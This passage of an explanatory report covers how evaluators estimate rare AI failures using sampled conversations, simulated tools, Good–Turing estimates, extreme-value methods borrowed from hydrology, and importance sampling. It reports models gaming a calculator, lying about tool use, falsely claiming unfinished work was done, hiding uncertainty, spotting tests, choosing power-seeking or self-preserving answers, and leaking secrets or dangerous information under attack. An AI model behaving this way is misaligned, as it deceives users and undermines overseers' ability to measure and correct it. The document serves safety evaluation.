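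Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long windows. The GPT-5 conversations cover three months, and the GPT-5.2 conversations run from December 11, 2025 to the end of January 2026. They measured the GPT-5.4 outcomes between March 12 and 26, so even the newest GPT-5.2 conversations were almost six weeks old when measurement began.

They later concluded that recent data might have been the better choice. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but for the behaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger. This evidence is weak because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and made other adjustments during these periods, which may have caused some of the weekly variation.

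A reasonable compromise is to use conversations from the last few weeks to estimate how common each kind of use is, and older conversations to find rare kinds that the recent ones might miss. The evaluator then has to give the older cases less weight, much like reweighting a sample to match an expected future mix of uses.

### The cost of an outdated record

WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, gives some idea of what happens when the record of use is two or three years old. Researchers collected it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for 100,000 of these conversations.

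*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that misalignment rates predicted from WildChat's old prompts were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. This is a modest loss of accuracy for ordinary chat. The old prompts could also reveal a new failure, as GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although the behaviour did not appear in real use until GPT-5.1 came out.

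Errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with tools, as for the rest. These behaviours include lying about tools and claiming to have finished unfinished work. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the same article gives an average error of only 3.6 times for all eight misalignment behaviours, six of which are the agent-linked ones. The two averages must come from different calculations, and a few huge misses may account for the larger one. It still makes sense that errors were larger for agent-linked behaviours, because about two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

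The two records differ in more than age. WildChat users were volunteers who knew that others would read their chats, and they used a plain chat page. The gap between 1.75 and 2.44 therefore reflects the combined effect of using a record that is old, public and self-selected. An evaluator with private but outdated logs might see a smaller gap. Neither figure applies to heavy agent use, because both comparisons use ordinary ChatGPT traffic as the reference.

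### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that models less often recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked it to label each one as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The traditional evaluations often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. How recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is a separate question, but a test that looks like ordinary use gives the model fewer clues to react to.

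This is harder when the AI system uses tools, because an unreleased coding agent cannot safely act on live systems during a test. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated version of the same work and was asked to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

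Later results were less reassuring. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the difference may come from Astra being more suspicious in general, and OpenAI therefore considers the 42.6% more informative. Comparing Astra's awareness in simulated tasks with its awareness in real ones would show how much of the difference comes from the simulation.

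### Estimating what the sample has missed

A sample can also show roughly how much use falls outside it. The method goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of cases sampled).

This method works because, if one conversation is removed from the sample at random, its kind will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of conversations whose kind appears only once therefore indicates how often a new conversation would be of a kind not in the sample.

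Suppose the evaluator of the pharmacy assistant samples 1,000 conversations and sorts them into 70 kinds.

| How often the kind appears | Number of kinds | Conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times or more | 22 | 871 |
| 2 to 9 times | 23 | 104 |
| Once | 25 | 25 |

The estimate is 25 ÷ 1,000, or 2.5%, so the sample's *coverage*, weighted by frequency, is about 97.5%. Dividing by the 70 kinds instead is an easy mistake that would give 36% and greatly exaggerate the gap. If the assistant has 10 million conversations a year, about 250,000 of them would be of kinds missing from the sample.

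The estimate has little systematic error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that its bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. Random error shrinks more slowly. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives a bound on this error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes four times as many conversations. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies the idea to knowledge that a language model has but has not yet shown. It warns of extremely high variance and uses a smoothed version of the estimate.

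A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to text that language models generate. When its software grouped only items with heavily overlapping wording, nearly every item became a separate kind, and the estimated chance of something new stayed near 100%. The pharmacy evaluator would get the same result by treating every combination of medicine, dose and question as a separate kind, and an estimate of zero by using a single kind called "questions about medicines". A sensible rule is to separate conversations when the assistant might fail at different rates in them, since the purpose is to find missing terms in the sum of w and f. It helps to try two or three groupings and report all the estimates.

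Evaluators can also estimate how often unseen kinds of misbehaviour occur by counting the kinds that appear only once in a sample. If an audit of 200,000 answers finds four such kinds, the chance that the next answer shows a new kind is about 4 in 200,000, or 200 cases in 10 million answers. If every kind found appears at least twice, the estimate is zero, but unseen kinds may still exist.

In all these uses the estimate assumes that cases are independent draws from unchanging conditions, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states in its account of the method. It therefore doesn't account for the customers' AI agents that might start contacting the pharmacy next month. It also measures the missing share of use, not of harm, so the unseen 2.5% could contain most of the dangerous conversations.

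### The detection floor and the excluded traffic

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, an evaluator would need about 600,000 messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate.

The lowest detectable rate is higher for behaviours that nobody has thought of, because the audit has to notice them first. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten such behaviours. With 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4, they could then be 95% confident of finding every new behaviour that occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. They found none. The assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten cases is strong. The main evidence for the audit's sensitivity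 is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common.

Grading errors matter more when a behaviour is rare. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 answers and the grader wrongly flags another one in 100,000, the measured rate is twice the true one. A rate of one in 200,000 is more than a thousand times the target for the hypothetical 12-month service, so estimating rates as low as the target requires extrapolating to rates nobody has observed.

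A larger sample can't make up for traffic that the evaluator leaves out. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from Codex or the API that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. Their main results therefore describe consumers' text chats. The sample would not include a pharmacy assistant built on one of these models, and it may underrepresent sensitive subjects, since people may well choose temporary chats to discuss them.

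### Working without private logs

Outside evaluators can run the same procedure on WildChat with any model they can access. They should place moderate trust in comparisons between models and less in the rates themselves. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two OpenAI models would show less of a given behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

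Most outsiders also cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether it meant to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misalignment behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without knowing how sure the model was.

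Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For 11 of these models, they could compare their ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for probing models with invented high-stakes conversations. The two rankings almost matched (rank correlation 0.97). This might mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may instead depend largely on common faults such as made-up facts, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare disasters. An OpenAI judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with an older OpenAI model barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out a bias shared by both judges.

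An evaluator who works for a company that uses an AI system, rather than for its developer, may have better data than WildChat. The pharmacy chain has its own conversations, including the business traffic that OpenAI left out. If its customers have agreed to this use, the chain can remove their names, replay a random sample whenever the developer offers a new model, and check the forecasts against its own records a month later. At 10 million conversations a year, it collects 200,000 in about a week.

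## Estimating rare failures from a limited sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of conversations of practical size, so evaluators have to extrapolate from events they can observe, as hydrologists do for a 1,000-year flood. AI researchers have recently adapted the hydrologists' statistical methods to language models.

### Fitting a curve to the worst events

Hydrologists usually fit the curve to yearly peaks, so a 30-year record gives them 30 values. Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, and a similar theorem covers maxima. If the distribution of the largest of many independent values settles into a stable form, that form must be a generalized extreme value distribution:

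chance that the yearly maximum is below x = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)).

Here μ is the location, σ the scale and ξ the shape. Solving for the level with a yearly exceedance probability of 1/T gives

level = μ + (σ/ξ) × ([−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1).

The shape parameter ξ matters most for rare events. When ξ is zero, each tenfold increase in the return period T adds about 2.3σ to the level. When ξ is positive, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. When ξ is negative, each adds less, and the level approaches an upper limit. The table applies the formula to the invented dike from earlier, with location and scale both equal to 1 and four different values of ξ.

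| Return period | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 3.0 m | 3.3 m | 3.5 m | 3.8 m |
| 100 years | 4.7 m | 5.6 m | 6.8 m | 8.5 m |
| 1,000 years | 6.0 m | 7.9 m | 11.0 m | 15.9 m |

A 30-year record contains about three floods above the 10-year level, where the four curves are less than a metre apart. It therefore provides little evidence about which curve is right, even though the 1,000-year level on the highest curve is more than twice that on the lowest. The sign convention for ξ varies across software and publications, so anyone who copies a fitted value should check which convention it uses.

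Yearly maxima leave out useful data, because the second-largest storm of a wet year may be bigger than the largest storm of a dry one. Hydrologists can instead use every storm above a chosen threshold. For a high enough threshold, the amounts by which storms exceed it approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*, with the same shape parameter ξ and its own scale s:

chance that an excess is larger than y = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/s) when ξ = 0.

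Suppose a gauge records more than 50 mm of rain in a day twice a year on average, and the amounts above 50 mm have a scale of 10 mm and a shape of zero. On average, one in 200 storms above this threshold then reaches the 100-year level, which is 50 + 10 × ln(200), or 103 mm. With a shape of 0.1, that level would be 120 mm. Choosing the threshold is a compromise, because ordinary storms distort the fit if it is too low and few storms are left to fit if it is too high.

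### Pooling sites and stating the uncertainty

A single gauge rarely has enough data to estimate the shape of the flood distribution reliably, so hydrologists borrow data from other places. In the UK method, which Vesuviano and Griffin revised in *The FEH 2025 statistical method update* (2025), analysts combine records from rivers with similar catchment areas, rainfall, soils, floodplains and lakes until they have 800 station-years of data, up from 500 in the previous version. They use the pooled records to estimate how much larger rare floods are than the typical yearly flood, which they estimate separately for the river in question. The revision lowered the method's measure of uncertainty for the 100-year flood by only about 5%, from 0.260 to 0.248. Extra station-years also add less information than extra years at one site, because a single storm can flood several neighbouring rivers. In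 a related US federal method, described in USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, analysts combine the skew of the floods at one gauge with a regional value.

An evaluator with few conversations from a new pharmacy assistant could likewise estimate the shape of the tail from data on similar assistants. This would work only if the new assistant's failures become rarer in the same way as theirs, which the evaluator would have to check.

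Even a long record leaves wide uncertainty about very rare events. In *Application of At-Site Peak-Streamflow Frequency Analyses for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities* (2017), Asquith, Kiang and Cohn fitted several distributions to 103 yearly peak flows of the Raritan River in New Jersey. They aimed to help the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judge flood risks at sites such as power plants.

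| Yearly exceedance probability | Estimate from the generalized extreme value distribution (thousand cubic feet per second) | 90% interval | Range of estimates from five distributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 28 | 25–32 | 27–28 |
| 1 in 100 | 48 | 35–69 | 46–55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 72 | 41–155 | 67–130 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 45–362 | 92–374 |
| 1 in a million | 144 | 48–2,158 | 144–7,069 |

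The 90% interval accounts only for chance variation in which floods occurred, and is calculated as if the chosen distribution were correct. Asquith and colleagues conclude that this variation is the larger source of uncertainty for floods no rarer than about 1 in 1,000, and that the choice of distribution matters more from about 1 in 10,000. All five distributions fit the observed floods reasonably well, so there is no way to tell from the data which one to trust at 1 in a million. An AI evaluator who extrapolates to failures that rare should expect the same problem and report the results from more than one distribution.

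### Giving each query a score

If a test records only passes and failures, and nothing has failed yet, evaluators have nothing to extrapolate from. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the query makes the model produce a given unwanted behaviour. An evaluator can estimate p by sending the same query many times and counting the bad answers. Two queries that both passed a single test may have p of one in 100 and one in a million, and these values show how much closer the first came to failure.

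This method ranks queries by how likely one model is to fail on them in one particular way. The ranking supplies part of the severity scale that conditions of AI use otherwise lack, but it does not measure how much harm the failure would do.

Jones and colleagues convert p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They assume that for the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

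ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. This is close to a threshold method from hydrology, with the tenth-highest score as the threshold and the shape parameter fixed at zero. Hydrologists usually estimate the shape from data. Jones and colleagues justify fixing it at zero partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training, and they suggest testing other shapes in future work.

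To forecast the worst of n queries, the evaluator finds the score that one query in n exceeds. The share is then 1/n, and its logarithm is −ln n, so

−ln n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has −b where this one has +b. The plus sign follows from the paper's previous line, and Schwarzer and Niekum give the same corrected form in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). Converting the score back to a probability gives p = exp(−e^(−ψ)). Together, the two steps mean that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, so the forecast is easy to do by hand.

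### A worked forecast

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5, when queries become ten times rarer. If this trend continues, −ln p falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
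| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

The fitted constants are a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. With the printed sign of b, the formula would forecast a probability of 99.6% for the worst query in 100,000. It would also give 98.6% for the worst query in 100, for which the evaluator measured one in a million. Checking the formula against the points it was fitted to takes a minute and would catch this error.

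The worst query accounts for only part of the risk. If each of the 100,000 queries gets one answer and the line holds throughout the riskiest 1%, the expected number of failures is about 0.13. The chance of at least one failure is then roughly one in eight, although no single query is likely to fail much more than a few per cent of the time. An owner who has set a limit for the whole period of use should compare that limit with this total.

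The forecast also needs an interval. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of at least about a third of its value. In this example, that uncertainty alone gives the 1.7% forecast a 90% interval of roughly 0.2% to 7%. Jones and colleagues did not give intervals for their forecasts, but they list this as a possible improvement.

### How accurate the forecasts were

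Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. They had a version of Claude without safety training write 100,000 queries about each of 19 chemical and biological topics. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

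The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Underestimates matter more for safety than overestimates. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the queries. The log-normal forecasts also tended to miss by more when they were too low. When the sample grew from 900 queries to 90,000, accuracy improved, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

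In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling repeatedly. This takes much less computation but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, they sent each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and counted useful answers. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. That experiment covered topics on which the model failed fairly often, because 100 answers are too few to distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from zero.

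They also tried the method on ordinary system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or health assistant. The behaviour they measured was choosing a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

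### What a change in the slope does

All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution. The method forecasts what happens with more queries, not different ones. Jones and colleagues point out that a beta test can partly correct for a difference between test and deployment, but not for changes over time. They also note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

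The forecast is sensitive to such changes. For example, new users could bring harder requests that change the slope of the line beyond the worst 1 in 1,000 queries, even if p at that point stays at one in 10,000.

| Factor by which −ln p falls at each tenfold step | Slope a | Forecast p for the worst 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | −10.3 | 0.3% |
| 1.5 (original) | −5.68 | 1.7% |
| 2 | −3.32 | 10% |
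| 3 | −2.10 | 36% |

When the factor rises from 1.5 to 2, the expected number of failures in 100,000 queries goes from about 0.13 to almost 0.6. A sample of 1,000 new queries might not reveal the change, since it would contain only about one query from the part of the line that has moved. Hydrologists face the same difficulty when they try to detect a trend in the shape parameter.

The extrapolated line can also be wrong when nothing changes over time, if the sample misses a rare kind of query. In the Raritan data, for example, the five largest floods all came from tropical cyclones, within the same five weeks of late summer. A curve fitted to a short record with no cyclones would describe only ordinary storms, however well it fitted them.

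Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a set of real conversations, and scored each one by the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, whereas Jones and colleagues saw overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically that a line through the ten highest scores tends to give slightly high forecasts when the tail is straight. A tail that bends upwards, or a rare kind of query missing from the sample, can outweigh this and make the forecast far too low.

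### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If common queries carry no information about rare ones, fitting a better curve will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

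One experiment tested this training on a small language model that had been told to keep a password secret. Each test set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891. The strongest attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so they were usually absent from the test set but present in deployment. On passwords the model had not seen in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, making a typical error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary training against leaks, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leaks far less likely.

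The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while simply training the agent to score well reduced it by a factor of 15. The method did better only when the forecasts of both agents were also corrected, which raised the factors to 52 and 26 respectively.

A model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum prevent this by blocking training signals that would raise a query's risk, and they recommend checking the result with measurements not used in training.

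Another experiment put only the mildest attacks in the test set and stronger ones in deployment. Before training, this mismatch raised the squared error from 3.1 to 13.8. Training reduced the error by about the same factor as before, but it needed examples of the stronger attacks. Evaluators concerned about next year's users don't have examples of those users' queries.

### Measuring very small probabilities

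The worked forecast needs elicitation probabilities as low as one in a million, and measuring one of these by plain repetition takes several million answers to a single query. *Importance sampling* can reduce the number. The evaluator makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often, samples answers from the copy, and then corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

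estimated p = average of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy), with harmless answers counted as zero.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each of them. The original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.2 ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who sampled 1,000 answers from the original instead would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

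Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied this to five open models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They first sent each model 313 plainly harmful requests, repeating each request 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once with its most likely words, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers then made unsafe copies of the models by shifting their internal activations towards compliance. Estimates made using the copies matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

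*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reach rare outputs. It estimates how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. A program cuts a story at a random point, lets the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unreadable text. It then corrects for that preference. Compared with directly sampling 4.2 million stories, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller, with narrower intervals in the tail, from about the same amount of generated text. Some tail estimates might still change substantially with longer runs, though probably not by an order of magnitude. The rare stories also showed how the model fails, as many of the hardest to read repeated one syllable dozens of times.

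This method suits readability, which has many intermediate values to guide the search. Deleting a database has none, because it either happens or does not. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues found that the story-rewriting approach produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They instead train the altered copy to make the event more likely, using a substitute measure that can guide training before any failure has occurred. They tested this on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked group, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. The tests used two small models, with up to about 2.6 billion parameters.

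Importance sampling can still give a falsely low answer. If the altered copy has learned one way of failing and the original model has three, most samples will miss the other two, and repeated estimates may agree closely but all be too low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered copy. It generates many answers at once with the original model, pauses at intervals, and copies the unfinished answers that look most likely to end in failure. Each copy carries a share of the weight of the answer it came from, and the total weight of the failures at the end is the estimate. The estimate is correct on average however the researchers choose which answers to copy, but a poor choice makes it very noisy.

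### From one query to many

A precise estimate of p for one query is little help in predicting p for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For Phi-4, the estimated p was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes and 19% for its most dangerous rewording. An evaluator who measured only the original wording would have considered the request almost perfectly safe.

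The evaluator therefore needs to sample queries as well as answers. One approach is to draw queries from recent use, estimate p for each by importance sampling, and fit Jones and colleagues' line to the highest scores. Outside evaluators usually cannot do this for commercial models, because the method needs an altered copy of the model, and making one requires access to the model's weights. Most of the evidence so far comes from single answers by small models rather than from agents that work for hours.

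Angell and colleagues tried a simpler version of the second step. If F is the share of test queries with p at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries has p above that level is 1 − F^n. They estimated F from 30% of their reworded requests and predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups. This is easier than forecasting for new kinds of requests.

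## Judging whether conditions are drifting and projecting the change

A tail fitted to last year's queries can forecast next year's worst failures only if the queries keep coming from the same distribution. Hydrologists have argued since 2008 about when to stop making the equivalent assumption about rivers and rain. Much of the argument is about how little a short record can show about a trend, even a real one.

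### The dispute over stationarity

In *Stationarity Is Dead* (2008), Milly, Betancourt and colleagues argued that water planners should stop assuming stationarity by default. Engineers had always known that dams, farming and natural swings in climate alter rivers, but had considered these effects small enough to ignore or correct for. Milly and colleagues thought human-caused warming had made the assumption untenable because it was changing both the averages and the extremes of rainfall and river flow. They wanted planners to use probabilities that change over time, estimated with help from climate models.

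The critics mostly accepted that the climate is changing, but doubted that anyone could estimate the change at one site, from a few decades of data, well enough to improve a design. Lins and Cohn, in *Stationarity: Wanted Dead or Alive?* (2011), pointed to long-term persistence, the tendency of wet years to cluster into wet decades. A 50-year record that happens to start in a dry spell and end in a wet one will show an upward trend, even though the river's flow may later fall again. They preferred a simple model with well-understood flaws to a sophisticated one that might not match reality.

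Montanari and Koutsoyiannis objected on more conceptual grounds in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards* (2014), arguing that stationarity is a property of a model, not of a river. A stationary model with persistence can produce large, long-lasting changes. To justify a nonstationary model, a hydrologist must be able to describe how the probabilities will change as a predictable function of time, and fitting a trend to past data does not show that the trend will continue.

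Serinaldi and Kilsby, in *Stationarity is undead* (2015), pointed out that adding a trend to a flood model means estimating at least one more parameter from the same few floods. The extra uncertainty can be larger than the error the trend was supposed to remove. They would keep the stationary model as the reference unless evidence from outside the flood record supports a predictable change.

Milly and colleagues argued from a physical cause, while their critics argued from what a record can support. A calculation shows that they can both be right about the same gauge.

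### A real trend that one gauge cannot reveal

Climate Central's 10% rise in Cincinnati's average rainfall intensity between 1970 and 2025 provides a realistic size for a trend. Suppose that the yearly maximum at one gauge really has risen by 10% on average over those 56 years, and that individual years vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. The standard error of a slope fitted to n yearly values is

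standard deviation × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n)).

Here the standard error of the estimated slope is 0.25% of the average per year, while the true slope is 0.18%. A test at the usual 5% level would detect the trend only about 11% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the gauge would need to run for about 137 years. Thirty gauges with independent errors would together have a 98% chance of detecting it after 56 years, but neighbouring gauges record many of the same storms, so the real chance would be lower.

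Hydrologists often use the *Mann–Kendall test*, which does not assume that a trend follows a straight line. It compares every pair of years and counts how often the later year has the larger value. A 56-year record has 1,540 pairs, and the later value must be larger in about 59% of them for the trend to be significant at the 5% level. To detect a sudden change, such as one caused by a new dam upstream or a relocated gauge, they can use *Pettitt's test*, which identifies the year that best divides the record into two parts with different values.

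Persistence makes these tests give too many false alarms. If each year's value has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous year's, and the correlation fades quickly after that, a test that should report a false trend 5% of the time will do so about 15% of the time. Persistence that lasts for decades causes even more false alarms, and its strength is hard to estimate from a short record.

Errors in the record can also create or hide a trend. The National Weather Service's *Hydrometeorological Design Studies Center Progress Report* (2026) describes a gauge in Murfreesboro, North Carolina, where an observer recorded 11.10 inches of rain during Hurricane Floyd in September 1999, but the archive listed 1.10. At another station, the typical yearly maximum looked too low because the archive lacked recent data, which analysts recovered from other weather service reports. Analysts now search for missing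 extreme storms and restore them if good documentation exists. An AI evaluator should check its records in the same way before concluding that a kind of failure has become more common, since a new reporting button or a changed grader can also produce an apparent increase.

### When to include a trend

Detecting a trend and using one in a projection are different problems. The designer at the invented gauge wants to know the average yearly maximum 25 years after the record ends. If the true trend continues, the available methods have these typical errors (root mean square, as a share of the average):

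| Method | Typical error |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore the trend | 10% |
| Estimate the trend from this gauge | 14% |
| Take the trend from outside evidence, with a standard error of half its size | 6% |

Estimating the trend makes the projection worse here, even though the trend is real. In general, fitting a straight line reduces the expected error only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of its estimate, and here the slope is only about three-quarters of that standard error. This result supports Serinaldi and Kilsby. The last row supports Milly and colleagues, because it shows that outside knowledge of the cause can be much more accurate than any estimate from the gauge data.

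The table doesn't show the direction of the errors, which matters for safety. Nearly all the error from ignoring the trend comes from estimates that are too low, while the fitted trend can be wrong in either direction. A designer protecting a hospital might reasonably accept the fitted trend's larger error to avoid a consistent underestimate.

The sensible rule from the dispute is to model a trend when there is both a statistical signal and a known cause. A regional or national data set is usually a better source for the signal than the local gauge, whose record can then be used to check for gross disagreement. A signal with no known cause is a reason to look for one, starting with the data. When there is a known cause but no signal anywhere, the absence counts against the projection if the effect should be large enough to see by now, but not if the cause is too new for its effect to show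 in the record.

### Covariates and allowances

Engineers project a change in two main ways. One is to let the parameters of the distribution depend on a *covariate*, a measurable quantity with which the probability of extremes changes. With global temperature G as the covariate, the location parameter of the generalized extreme value distribution might be

μ = μ₀ + μ₁G,

with a similar equation for the scale. Because the shape is so hard to estimate, hydrologists usually keep it constant. Temperature is usually a better covariate than the calendar year. It is closer to the cause, and the projection can then follow different assumptions about future warming, whereas a trend in years continues at the same rate whatever happens to emissions.

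The other way is to multiply the present estimate by an *allowance*:

future rainfall = present rainfall × (1 + α)^ΔT,

where α is the increase per degree and ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius. Physics supplies a starting value for α. According to the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. If a storm turns the same fraction of that vapour into rain, its rainfall also rises by 7%. One degree would raise Cincinnati's three-hour, 1,000-year level from 4.83 to about 5.17 inches, and the 5.07 inches that fell in July 2026 would no longer reach it.

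In real storms, other conditions change too. Condensing vapour releases heat, which can strengthen the updraft and draw in more moisture, especially in short, intense storms. Changes in wind patterns can send storms elsewhere. Wasko, Westra and colleagues reviewed the evidence for Australia in *A systematic review of climate change science relevant to Australian design flood estimation* (2024). The national guide, *Australian Rainfall and Runoff*, adopted their central rates the same year. The table applies these rates, and their uncertainty ranges, to three degrees of warming.

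| Storm duration | Increase per degree | Increase after 3°C | Range after 3°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One hour or less | 15% (range 7–28%) | 52% | 23–110% |
| 24 hours or more | 8% (range 2–15%) | 26% | 6–52% |

A rate of 7% per degree would give 23%. The physical relation therefore gives the right direction, and roughly the right size for long storms, but the central estimate for short storms is twice the 23% figure.

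The Environment Agency, which oversees flood planning in England, publishes allowances by date instead of by degree of warming. In 2016 it told developers to add 20% to peak rainfall for 2070–2115 as a central estimate, or 40% as an upper one. In 2022 it replaced these national figures with separate ones for each group of river catchments. A development planned to last beyond 2100 has to use the upper figure, while one planned to end between 2061 and 2100 can use the central figure for the 2070s.

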